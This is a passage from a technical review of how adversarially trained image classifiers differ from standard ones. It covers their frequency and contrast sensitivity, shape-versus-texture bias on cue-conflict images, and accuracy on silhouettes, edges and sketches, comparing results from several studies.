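Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the low-frequency preference. Li and colleagues made hybrid images from the low frequencies of one photograph and the high frequencies of another. As they raised the cutoff between the two, adversarially trained networks switched to the class of the low-frequency photograph earlier than standard networks did. Yin and colleagues added single waves of fixed ℓ2 norm to test images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network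 made far fewer errors at higher frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies from the images hardly lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network, whose filters were also smoother.

The frequency account fits ImageNet less well. Li and colleagues found that blurring the input reproduced the behaviour of robust networks less closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and suggested that some robust features of larger images may not be entirely low-frequency. This is consistent with the contrast-and-area calculation, which does not rule out fine patterns with high contrast.

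### Low contrast hurts more than lost detail

Gavrikov and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on altered images from 16 classes, where guessing gives 6.25%. Each figure averages several strengths of the alteration:

| Test images | Standard ResNet-50 | ℓ2, budget 3 | ℓ∞, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered contrast | 83.62% | 32.12% | 29.25% |
| High-pass | 33.67% | 26.17% | 30.70% |
| Low-pass | 38.98% | 40.31% | 38.52% |

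They attribute the losses to the frequency content of the training images. Adversarial changes are small, so the altered images have nearly the same spectrum as ordinary photographs. Training on more such images could harm performance on images with other spectra, especially when the difference lies in the low frequencies. They add that textures contain high frequencies while shapes need low ones, so a network that does not use high frequencies should shift towards shape. They write that performance also declined consistently on low-pass images, but the ℓ2 network gained 1.3 points there. They acknowledge that frequency does not explain every result.

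The high-pass result is weak evidence for the shift. The ℓ2 network lost 7.5 points, but it also lost 13 points on clean images, so some of the drop may reflect its lower accuracy in general. The loss of 51.5 points on contrast-altered images is much harder to attribute to a general decline.

Contrast and area offer a direct explanation. Blending an image with mid-grey until 20% of its contrast remains multiplies every amplitude by 0.2. In the invented example, the change needed to overturn the mean-colour cue falls from 11.2 to 2.2, and the change needed to overturn the strong texture falls from 10 to 2. Both are now below the budget of 3, so these cues are as faint as those the network learned to ignore during adversarial training. A standard network can still use them.

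A preference for low frequencies does not by itself predict this loss, because lowering the contrast weakens all frequencies equally. Yin and colleagues look instead at the difference between the original and altered images. That difference is mostly low-frequency, because photographs are, and robust networks are more sensitive to low-frequency changes. This would also explain why adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Both explanations fit the contrast results, but testing faint coarse patterns and strong fine ones separately would distinguish them.

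### Whether frequency is the cause

Two interventions suggest that frequency preferences are at most a partial cause of robustness. In one, Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise, matching the noise's average frequency content to that of artificial fog. If frequency content determined robustness, this training should have helped against fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

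In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that become more robust when training aligns their internal responses with recordings from the human brain. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.87) and even more closely with reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles (0.98). The team then trained new networks on image sets in which 30% or 50% of the images had all frequencies outside a chosen band scrambled. A bias towards the middle band lowered robustness, while a bias towards low frequencies raised it only modestly, even though the low-frequency bias changed the networks' frequency reliance much more than brain alignment had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency preferences are mainly a by-product.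 Their networks were not adversarially trained, so the evidence is indirect, but it fits the contrast-and-area account because scrambling teaches a network which frequencies to use without teaching it to disregard faint patterns within them.

A different measurement seems to contradict the low-frequency account. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to grey images at 20% contrast, one frequency band at a time, and recorded how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. Noise disrupted human recognition only within a band one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, whereas the bands of the 76 networks they tested were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias, but adversarial training widened the bands further even though it raises shape bias.

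The low contrast of the test images may be part of the reason robust networks' bands look wide. A robust network that already does poorly at 20% contrast needs little extra noise in any band to fall to 50% accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, corrected for this by dividing accuracy under noise by accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. They tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, and found that none of the three measures they used (the band, frequency preferences and shape bias) predicted generalisation on every test.

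Subramanian and colleagues also report that the band's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explain 51% of the variation in shape bias across all networks. The same three properties explain 66% of the variation in robust accuracy among adversarially trained networks, but that figure comes from a series of only ten ResNet-50s. With so few networks, three unrelated quantities would by chance explain about a third of the variation on average.

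### Signal strength without an attacker

Standard networks also favour cues that cover more of the image. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, built artificial images from three shapes, three textures and four colours. Each class was defined by a pair of these features, and the ResNet-18s trained on the images could identify a class by either one. The test images combined features from different classes. The networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. The networks also preferred a feature less when its hue varied, when it resembled another class's feature or when it was missing from some training images.

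Size is one of several properties that make a cue easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease *availability* and distinguishes it from how well the cue predicts the label. The paper finds that networks can favour a more available cue over a more predictive one, and its theory predicts this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs but not for linear networks. Adversarial training therefore strengthens a tendency that standard networks already have, and makes cues below a minimum strength useless.

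The area of a cue also affects the standard test of shape against texture. In Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images, the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. When Wolff and Wolff whitened the background, the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3% without retraining. When they also halved the size of the object, it rose to 87.7%. Robust networks choose shape more often even on the original images, where area favours texture, so area in the test image cannot explain their choice. The contrast of the textures might explain it, or the networks may have learned during training that textures in ordinary photographs are seldom strong enough to withstand an attack.

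## Do robust networks prefer shape to texture?

Robust networks prefer shape to texture on cue-conflict images, the usual test of this preference. These images are artificial, and how researchers make and score them affects what the result means for ordinary photographs.

### Making cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures are typically patches of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no typical surface, so for these they used photographs of many objects of the same kind, such as clocks, side by side. They kept only photographs that four standard CNNs all classified correctly.

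They then merged objects with textures by iterative style transfer. This method passes images through a trained CNN and records the response F_ik of each channel i at each position k. The responses themselves describe the content of an image, including where things are. Its style is described by the Gram matrix

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

which records how strongly channels i and j respond together. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix keeps no record of where anything is. Style transfer then adjusts the pixels of a new image x by gradient descent to minimise

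$$\lVert F(x) - F(\text{object})\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert G(x) - G(\text{texture})\rVert^2$$

where β sets the weight of the texture. The result keeps the layout of the object photograph and takes its local patterns from the texture photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so they don't conflict. That leaves 1,200 images for measuring shape bias.

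### From 1,000 classes to one ratio

An ImageNet network gives a probability for each of 1,000 classes, but the test has 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues match classes to categories with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Chen and colleagues average the probabilities of all the classes in a category, while Burgert and colleagues add them up.

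Summing the probabilities in each category can give a different answer from averaging them, because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and very few kinds of elephant. Suppose a network spreads a probability of 0.60 evenly over 100 breeds of dog and gives a total of 0.04 to two kinds of elephant. Dog has the higher sum, but elephant has the higher average (0.02, against 0.006 for dog).

Both methods ignore classes outside the 16 categories. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" can therefore count as having answered "cat" if it ranks "cat" highest among the 16. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction. With all 1,000 classes available, ImageNet-trained CNNs on average identified the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With restricted answers, the figures were 20% and 30%. The restriction therefore raised shape's share of these shape and texture answers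 from 16% to 40% without any change to the networks.

Shape bias counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that picks categories at random scores 50%, because it matches the shape as often as the texture. A network that becomes worse at recognising both therefore drifts towards 50%, so only a score clearly above 50% shows a preference for shape. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, people scored 95.9% and the four standard CNNs scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

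### A large shift in three architectures

Chen and colleagues ran this test on three CNN architectures, comparing a standard network with one trained adversarially under an ℓ2 budget of 3:

| Architecture | Shape bias, standard | Shape bias, robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.39% | 65.32% | +38.9 points |
| GoogLeNet | 25.08% | 65.56% | +40.5 points |
| ResNet-50 | 22.20% | 70.36% | +48.2 points |

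Each figure comes from a single network, and shape bias can vary considerably between standard networks of the same design. Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% for a standard AlexNet, over 16 points more than Chen and colleagues did, and 31.2% for GoogLeNet. The two studies took these networks from different collections. For ResNet-50, both used the copy distributed with the software library PyTorch, and their figures differ by no more than 0.1 points. These differences between standard networks are much smaller than the difference between a standard network and a robust one.

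Sampling error is also too small to matter here. Chen and colleagues counted only images that a network assigned to the shape's category or the texture's, which left 669 to 877 of the 1,200, depending on the network. With 669 images, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. It may be somewhat larger because the images reuse the same 208 photographs.

The excluded images, where a network's answer matched neither cue, are a bigger problem, because a network's shape bias can rise just because it recognises fewer textures. They made up 27% to 44% of the images, depending on the network.

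### Other norms, budgets and architectures

Gavrikov and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting *shape accuracy*, the share of all images that a network assigns to the shape's category. Answers that match neither cue lower this score instead of being left out of it.

They tested publicly available networks trained with nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They also tested XCiT transformers. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare distant parts of an image directly, whereas a CNN builds up a representation of the image from small filters.

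| Network | Standard | ℓ2, budget 3 | ℓ∞, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.61% | 44.30% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.42% | 43.98% | 43.05% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 18.28% | 43.28% | 44.92% |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 25.55% | not tested | 46.80% |

People scored 77.55%. In the CNNs, shape accuracy rose consistently as the training budget grew, under both norms, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The standard and robust ResNets also came from the same research group, which reduces the chance that other differences in training explain the result. The comparison between standard and robust transformers is weaker because those models came from different groups. Size made little difference to the robust transformers. The largest, with four times as many parameters as XCiT-S12, scored 48.83%.

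The choice of norm hardly matters either. In the same study, ℓ∞ training preserved more of the ability to use fine detail than ℓ2 training did, yet the two kinds of ResNet-50 differ by less than a point in shape accuracy. A network can therefore keep more of its ability to use fine detail without choosing texture over shape noticeably more often.

The ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 names the shape in cue-conflict images more than twice as often as the standard network, even though its clean accuracy is lower (62.83% compared with 75.80%). This does not prove that it has become better at recognising shapes. A standard network may detect the cat's outline but classify the image as an elephant because the evidence from the skin is stronger. If adversarial training weakened only the response to the skin, the network would classify more of these images as cats without responding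 more strongly to the outline.

### How the answers divide

Shape bias and shape accuracy can differ greatly for the same observer. People have a shape bias of about 96% and a shape accuracy of about 78%, because some of their answers match neither cue. For robust ResNet-50s, the figures are about 70% and 44%.

Dividing shape accuracy by shape bias gives roughly the share of all images that received either a shape or a texture answer. For the standard ResNet-50 this is 17.42% / 0.2220, or 78.5%. For the robust one it is 43.98% / 0.7036, or 62.5%. The shape accuracies come from Gavrikov and colleagues and the shape biases from Chen and colleagues, so the calculation combines similar but not identical networks. Their two robust ResNet-50s differ by about five points in clean accuracy.

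The result does not quite fit Chen and colleagues' own counts. None of their networks gave a shape or texture answer on more than 877 of the 1,200 images, or 73%, so 78.5% is too high for their standard ResNet-50. One likely reason is that Gavrikov and colleagues kept the 80 images whose shape and texture match, since their percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 1,280 but not out of 1,200. A network can classify those 80 correctly from either cue, which inflates the shape accuracy of a network that relies on texture.

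A safer estimate uses only Chen and colleagues' figures. Multiplying each shape bias by the smallest and largest number of counted images gives a range for every type of answer:

| Answer | Standard, both studies combined | Robust, both studies combined | Standard, Chen and colleagues only | Robust, Chen and colleagues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 17% | 44% | 12–16% | 39–51% |
| Texture | 61% | 19% | 43–57% | 17–22% |
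| Neither | 22% | 37% | 27–44% | 27–44% |

Even in the least favourable case, shape answers rise by about 23 points and texture answers fall by more than 21, so both changes contribute to the higher shape bias. The combined estimate also suggests that robust networks more often give answers matching neither cue, but the ranges are too wide to confirm this.

### Objections to the test images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue that determines a network's answer in a conflict is not necessarily one the network needs. They also make three specific criticisms of the cue-conflict test, all concerning Geirhos and colleagues' original comparison between people and standard CNNs. These criticisms have different consequences for a comparison between standard and robust networks.

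They first object that the texture cues are not purely texture. Style transfer also carries over colours, contours and parts of silhouettes, so an image of a boat with the texture of chairs contains recognisable pieces of chair. A network that answers "chair" may be using local shape. Kim and colleagues found supporting evidence by comparing how well networks recognise each class in different kinds of image. Recognition of the stylised textures was correlated with recognition of pure shape images, which should not happen if the textures contain no shape. Recognition of the stylised shapes was correlated mainly with recognition of edge drawings, and not with recognition of silhouettes. Adversarial training may therefore be changing, in part, which kinds of contour a network prefers.

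Since the colours come from the texture photograph, a network that relied mainly on colour would count as biased towards texture. Robust networks mostly choose the shape, so colour does not usually override shape for them, at least in these images.

The next objection is that the texture also covers the background, which gives texture an advantage over shape. Wolff and Wolff reduced this imbalance by whitening the background. Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar control, cutting texture photographs to the outline of an object and leaving the background white. Standard CNNs showed a weaker texture bias on these images, although Geirhos and colleagues considered them harder to interpret. The objection does not weaken the finding for robust networks, because they classify by shape despite the imbalance.

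Burgert and colleagues also argue that the answer screen steered people towards shape. Participants clicked on one of 16 icons showing the outlines of typical objects, which may have encouraged them to match outlines when they were unsure. Geirhos and colleagues also tested people who were told to ignore the shape and report the texture, and these participants still showed a substantial shape bias. However, they used the same icons, so this control does not answer the objection. Because the objection applies only to the human scores, it weakens the claim that adversarial training makes networks more like people. It does not affect the difference between standard and robust networks.

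Both kinds of network see the same images, so these flaws alone cannot explain a 40-point difference between them. The way the images were made might explain some of it. Style transfer defines texture by the responses of a standard CNN and changes pixels until those responses match a target, much as attackers make adversarial examples. Some of the texture may therefore consist of faint patterns that standard networks detect and robust networks have learned to disregard. Testing robust networks on the cut-out textures, which come directly from photographs, would show how much these patterns matter. The choice of source photographs also favours standard networks, since Geirhos and colleagues selected textures that four of them recognised.

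People also have trouble recognising the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name the cues and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict set but only 0.29 for the textures. For Kim and colleagues' own images, which they selected and checked for recognisable cues, kappa was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

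This difference could help explain why Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of adversarial training on shape preference in their own images. If robust networks ignore weak textures but can still use strong ones, their preference for shape should shrink when the textures are clearer. Kim and colleagues also used different image categories and a different score, based on how highly a network ranks the correct class among all its classes, and either change could contribute to the result. The preference for shape is therefore well established for stylised images but may not hold for all images in which shape and texture conflict.

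### Removing cues instead of setting them against each other

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead of preference. They chose 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a standard ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but preserves strong edges, and colour by converting the photographs to grey.

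Twenty people classified the same images, this time by clicking on written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. It includes two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with a basic procedure and one with a modern procedure that varies the training images more heavily.

| Suppressed cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
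|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

On this measure, the basic ResNet-50 relies far more on local shape than on texture, which is Burgert and colleagues' main evidence against the texture bias. They also tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the network relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of them.

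The comparison between cues is less reliable than it looks, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues checked the alterations with two measures of texture (local variation in brightness and high-frequency energy) and two of shape (the similarity of edges and brightness gradients). The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while 6 by 6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

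Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The added edges also interrupt some real contours, so this control slightly overstates how much accuracy is lost to artefacts. Even so, the artificial edges may account for up to half of the loss at that grid size.

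Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the unequal strength. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements of the detail in its regions, without using a neural network. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered images. Separability J is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage that an alteration does is

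$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

A Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as they were before the images were altered. At comparable SDI values, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy when blurring weakened the texture than when smooth warping weakened the shape. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, which is the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result.

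The matching may not be the only cause of this reversal, since Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. They replaced the shuffling with warping, which adds no artificial edges, and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which damages contours more. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, Gaussian blur leaves 66% of the shape and the bilateral filter 80%. Jiang and colleagues' scale is also questionable because they fitted it to the same 800 images they then altered, using up to 512 dimensions. Some of the separation between the clean categories may therefore be a chance fit that almost any alteration would destroy. Whether standard CNNs rely more on shape or on texture remains unsettled, and the answer depends on how researchers remove each cue.

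### Reliance in robust networks

Burgert and colleagues tested twelve networks, none of them adversarially trained. Jiang and colleagues describe their five CNNs only as ImageNet-trained, and no later study appears to have applied either method to adversarially trained networks. Results for standard networks cannot stand in for these missing tests, because training can greatly change how much a given architecture relies on local shape. The modern training procedure more than doubled the accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept without local shape.

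The existing evidence is partial. Chen and colleagues shuffled pieces of photographs and found that robust networks lost more accuracy than standard ones, which suggests that they rely more on spatial arrangement. The artificial edges created by shuffling complicate this result, because robust networks may react to them differently.

For texture, the closest substitute is Gavrikov and colleagues' test on blurred images, since Jiang and colleagues also suppress texture by blurring. On unblurred images of the same kind, in colour or grey, the standard ResNet-50 scored 97.19% and the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 scored 92.81%. After blurring, the standard network kept 36% of its above-chance accuracy, the ℓ2 network 39% and the ℓ∞ network 38%.

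If robust networks needed texture much less than standard ones, blurring should harm them much less. The difference is only two or three points, although shape bias differs by almost 50 points between standard and robust ResNet-50s. The test is crude, because strong blurring also removes local contours, and a greater dependence on contours could hide a smaller dependence on texture. The evidence therefore supports a change in which cue determines the classification when shape and texture conflict in stylised images, but it does not yet establish a similar change in how much robust networks need each cue to classify ordinary photographs.

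## How accurate robust networks are on shape alone

Researchers test how well a network can use shape alone by showing it images that keep an object's shape but lose its ordinary texture. Robust networks usually classify silhouettes more accurately than standard ones do, but results on edge maps and sketches are mixed. A 2026 study found a robust network no better than a standard one on any of four kinds of shape-only image. Even on the kinds of image where robust networks improve most over standard ones, they misclassify many objects that they recognise in photographs.

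### Stylised, saturated and shuffled photographs

Zhang and Zhu used Caltech-256, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images. They trained eleven ResNet-18s on each dataset. Nine were robust networks trained with different attacks and budgets, one was a standard network, and one was a control, which they underfitted on ordinary images to bring its clean accuracy close to that of some robust networks. On Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, training started from weights pretrained to classify ImageNet.

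They first compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's confidence in a class. They made the maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 100 copies of an image with random noise added. The robust networks' maps were sparse and followed the contours of objects, even in stylised images, while the standard networks' maps were noisy. Researchers are still studying why the robust networks' maps are sparse, including in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026).

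The maps are weak evidence about shape. Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to small pixel changes, so it should make the maps less noisy whichever cues the network uses. The effect also depends on the attack. Zhang and Zhu trained one network against small spatial distortions instead of changes to pixel values. They report that the average distance between its saliency maps was close to that of a standard network and much higher than that of a network trained with PGD.

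They then measured accuracy on three kinds of altered image. Stylised images take their texture from a randomly chosen painting, so the texture does not point to any class. Shuffled images lose their shapes but keep local texture. Saturated images have pixel values close to 0 or 1. For a value v and saturation level p, the new value is

$$v' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

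At p = 2 the image does not change. At p = 1,024, the highest level in the study, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.998 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.002.

The table gives results for Caltech-256. Apart from clean accuracy, each score covers only the images that the network classified correctly before the alteration.

| Network | Clean | Stylised | Saturated (p = 1,024) | Shuffled 2 × 2 | Shuffled 4 × 4 | Shuffled 8 × 8 |
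|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 84.76% | 51.50% | 10.84% |
| Underfitted | 69.04% | 9.75% | 23.08% | 75.59% | 33.41% | 6.03% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 78.11% | 35.03% | 8.42% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 58.13% | 20.14% | 7.70% |

The robust networks are more accurate than standard ones when images lose their original texture, and less accurate when parts of the image are rearranged. The same pattern holds on Tiny ImageNet. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 raised accuracy from 7.25% to 18.81% on stylised images and from 1.93% to 33.96% on saturated images, but lowered it from 24.87% to 16.05% on images shuffled in a 4 by 4 grid.

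Robust networks gain only a little on stylised Caltech-256 images, and the gain depends on how they are scored. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after stylising. That share is 14.0% for the standard network and 13.1% for the robust network with a budget of 8/255, which therefore loses its advantage. The robust network with a budget of 1/255 still does better than the standard one, at 17.5%.

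The underfitted control also shows that shuffling exaggerates the effect of adversarial training. On the 4 by 4 grid, the robust network with a budget of 8/255 scored 31 points below the standard network, but the control, which had no adversarial training, scored 18 points below the standard network. More than half of the 31-point gap may therefore come from whatever makes a less accurate network worse at recognising fragments.

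Saturation produced the largest gains, but the rise from 20.03% to 51.91% does not measure shape alone, because saturation does more than remove texture. It raises contrast, and robust networks depend unusually heavily on contrast, as their losses on faded images showed. It also turns faint grain around mid-grey into strong black and white specks. If it acts on each colour channel separately, it leaves up to eight vivid colours, which a network could use along with the outlines.

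Zhang and Zhu also tested networks on Caltech-256 images with the high frequencies removed. An ℓ∞-trained network kept 71.1% accuracy, against 15.8% for the standard network. On images with only the high frequencies, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. Gavrikov and colleagues found far smaller differences on ImageNet, where standard and robust ResNet-50s were almost equally accurate on blurred images. The datasets, filters and networks all differ, so the effect of removing fine detail probably depends on how much of it a filter removes.

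### Texture-free ImageNet images

Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on ImageNet, using the three pairs of networks whose shape bias they had measured. They tested each pair only on the validation images that both networks classified correctly, so both start at 100% accuracy. That left 17,693 images for the AlexNet pair, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50.

They removed texture in three ways. They made stylised images by applying random styles with style transfer, and black-and-white images with potrace, a program that traces the dark areas of a picture with smooth curves. They made silhouettes with DeepLab, a network that marks which pixels belong to which object, and for these they kept only images from the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test. They also made scrambled images by shuffling the pieces of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids, and averaged the accuracies.

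| Test images | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised | 6.31% | 9.11% | 13.74% | 12.54% | 10.68% | 15.62% |
| Black-and-white | 20.08% | 35.25% | 43.48% | 44.55% | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 7.72% | 9.30% | 10.17% | 24.12% | 3.95% | 22.30% |
| Scrambled | 34.59% | 16.92% | 49.74% | 31.15% | 58.04% | 34.46% |

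Chen and colleagues write that robust networks "consistently" outperformed standard ones on all three texture-free sets, but in the table the robust GoogLeNet scored 1.2 points lower than the standard one on stylised images. On black-and-white images, the robust networks' advantage ranged from one point for GoogLeNet to 15 for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 gap is so large mainly because the standard ResNet-50 did unusually badly, scoring less than half as much as the standard GoogLeNet.

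Black-and-white images also keep details inside the outline, such as eyes, windows, wheels and a zebra's stripes. Silhouettes remove these details, and the robust ResNet-50 classified fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes correctly, although it had recognised all the original photographs.

The same network scored 34.46% on scrambled images, where shape, its supposed main cue, is badly damaged. That is higher than its silhouette score, but the two can't be compared directly because the tests are scored differently. Any ImageNet class in the right category counts as correct for a silhouette, such as "sandpiper" for a bird, while the network has to name the exact class out of 1,000 for a scrambled image. The silhouette test also covers only some of the images.

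The scrambled score is also an average over three very different grids. A 2 by 2 grid leaves quarters of the picture intact, and these often contain whole heads or wheels. In Zhang and Zhu's Caltech-256 results, the 2 by 2 grid accounts for about two thirds of the average for the robust network with a budget of 8/255. If ImageNet is similar, much of the 34.46% comes from images that still contain large pieces of shape. The score still shows that a robust network can recognise many objects without their complete outlines.

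### Silhouettes, edges and sketches

Gavrikov and colleagues used the same 16 categories for every kind of image, so chance accuracy is 6.25%. They took the images from existing datasets, including those by Geirhos and colleagues. The robust CNNs in the table were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and the robust transformer with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Each cell gives the standard network's score followed by the robust network's.

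| Network | Silhouettes | Edges | Sketches | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41.88% / 61.25% | 18.12% / 27.50% | 59.00% / 51.12% | 36.00% / 39.50% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.12% / 60.62% | 23.75% / 25.62% | 61.25% / 59.38% | 34.38% / 41.75% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 56.88% / 60.00% | 28.75% / 28.12% | 64.12% / 60.00% | 36.50% / 42.88% |
| XCiT-S12 | 61.88% / 63.75% | 37.50% / 31.87% | 71.12% / 70.75% | 57.75% / 48.75% |
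| People | 75.31% | 87.12% | 91.62% | 47.12% |

For ResNet-50, accuracy rises by 12.5 points on silhouettes, barely changes on edges and falls slightly on sketches. Geirhos and colleagues made the edge images from 160 photographs, so the gain of 1.9 points on edges is three images. The silhouette scores also correspond to whole numbers out of 160, which makes that gain 20 images. If the way they selected the photographs favours either kind of network, it should favour standard ones.

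All four robust networks score between 60% and 64% on silhouettes, while the standard ones range from 42% to 62%. Adversarial training therefore helps most where the standard network scored lowest, and it barely helps the transformer. On stylised images, the robust transformer scores nine points lower than the standard one.

The difference between silhouettes and line drawings fits the contrast-and-area account. A silhouette is a large area of uniform tone, while edges and sketches consist mostly of thin lines. In ordinary photographs, such lines are often faint enough for an attacker to erase. A network that has learned to ignore them in photographs may also make little use of them in a drawing, even when they are black on white. People, by contrast, recognise sketches and edges better than silhouettes. The robust ResNet-50 comes within 15 points of human accuracy on silhouettes but is more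 than 60 points behind on edges.

### A contrary result

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) directly challenge the idea that robust networks are better at using shape in *The Shape of Events*. They mainly studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel and so capture contours more reliably than textures. They used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet as a teacher. A second network, the student, learned from ordinary photographs to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's probabilities. They compared the student with other ResNet-34s, including a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

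They tested all of these networks on altered versions of the ImageNet validation images and on sketches from a separate collection, ImageNet-Sketch. The networks had to choose among 1,000 classes, so chance accuracy is 0.1%. The last two columns give the above-chance share.

| Test images | Standard | Robust | Share kept, standard | Share kept, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.90% | 66.02% | 100% | 100% |
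| Sketches | 23.70% | 21.27% | 32% | 32% |
| Black-and-white | 41.39% | 29.78% | 56% | 45% |
| Canny edges | 10.83% | 4.43% | 15% | 7% |
| Silhouettes | 3.30% | 3.28% | 4% | 5% |

Kihara and colleagues conclude that adversarial training suppresses texture without making the network recognise objects from shape. The raw scores support this on all four tests, but the silhouette difference is effectively a tie, at 0.02 points, or about ten images out of 50,000.

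The sketches show why clean accuracy has to enter the comparison. The robust network scores 2.4 points lower on sketches, but it also scores 7.9 points lower on photographs. The above-chance shares are

$$\frac{23.70 - 0.1}{73.90 - 0.1} = 32.0\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{21.27 - 0.1}{66.02 - 0.1} = 32.1\%$$

so the two networks keep the same fraction of their accuracy. The robust network is a weaker classifier overall, and sketches do not put it at any further disadvantage. On black-and-white images and Canny edges, by contrast, it loses a larger fraction than the standard network does. (Canny is a standard algorithm that reduces a photograph to thin white edges on black.)

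A network with lower clean accuracy can still do better on shape. The student of the event-camera network had lower clean accuracy than the standard network, at 69.70%, but beat it on all four tests. So did a network that Kihara and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised photographs, which reached 30.84% on sketches and 25.77% on Canny edges.

The adversarially trained network was among the worst at recognising objects from shape alone, even though it chose shape over texture most often on the cue-conflict images. Its shape bias on those images was 57.2%, the highest of the nine main networks in the study, compared with 42.8% for the network trained partly on stylised images and 21.2% for the standard network.

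### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most on black-and-white images. Chen and colleagues found a gain of 37 points for a robust ResNet-50, while Kihara and colleagues found a loss of almost 12 for a robust ResNet-34. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this conflict.

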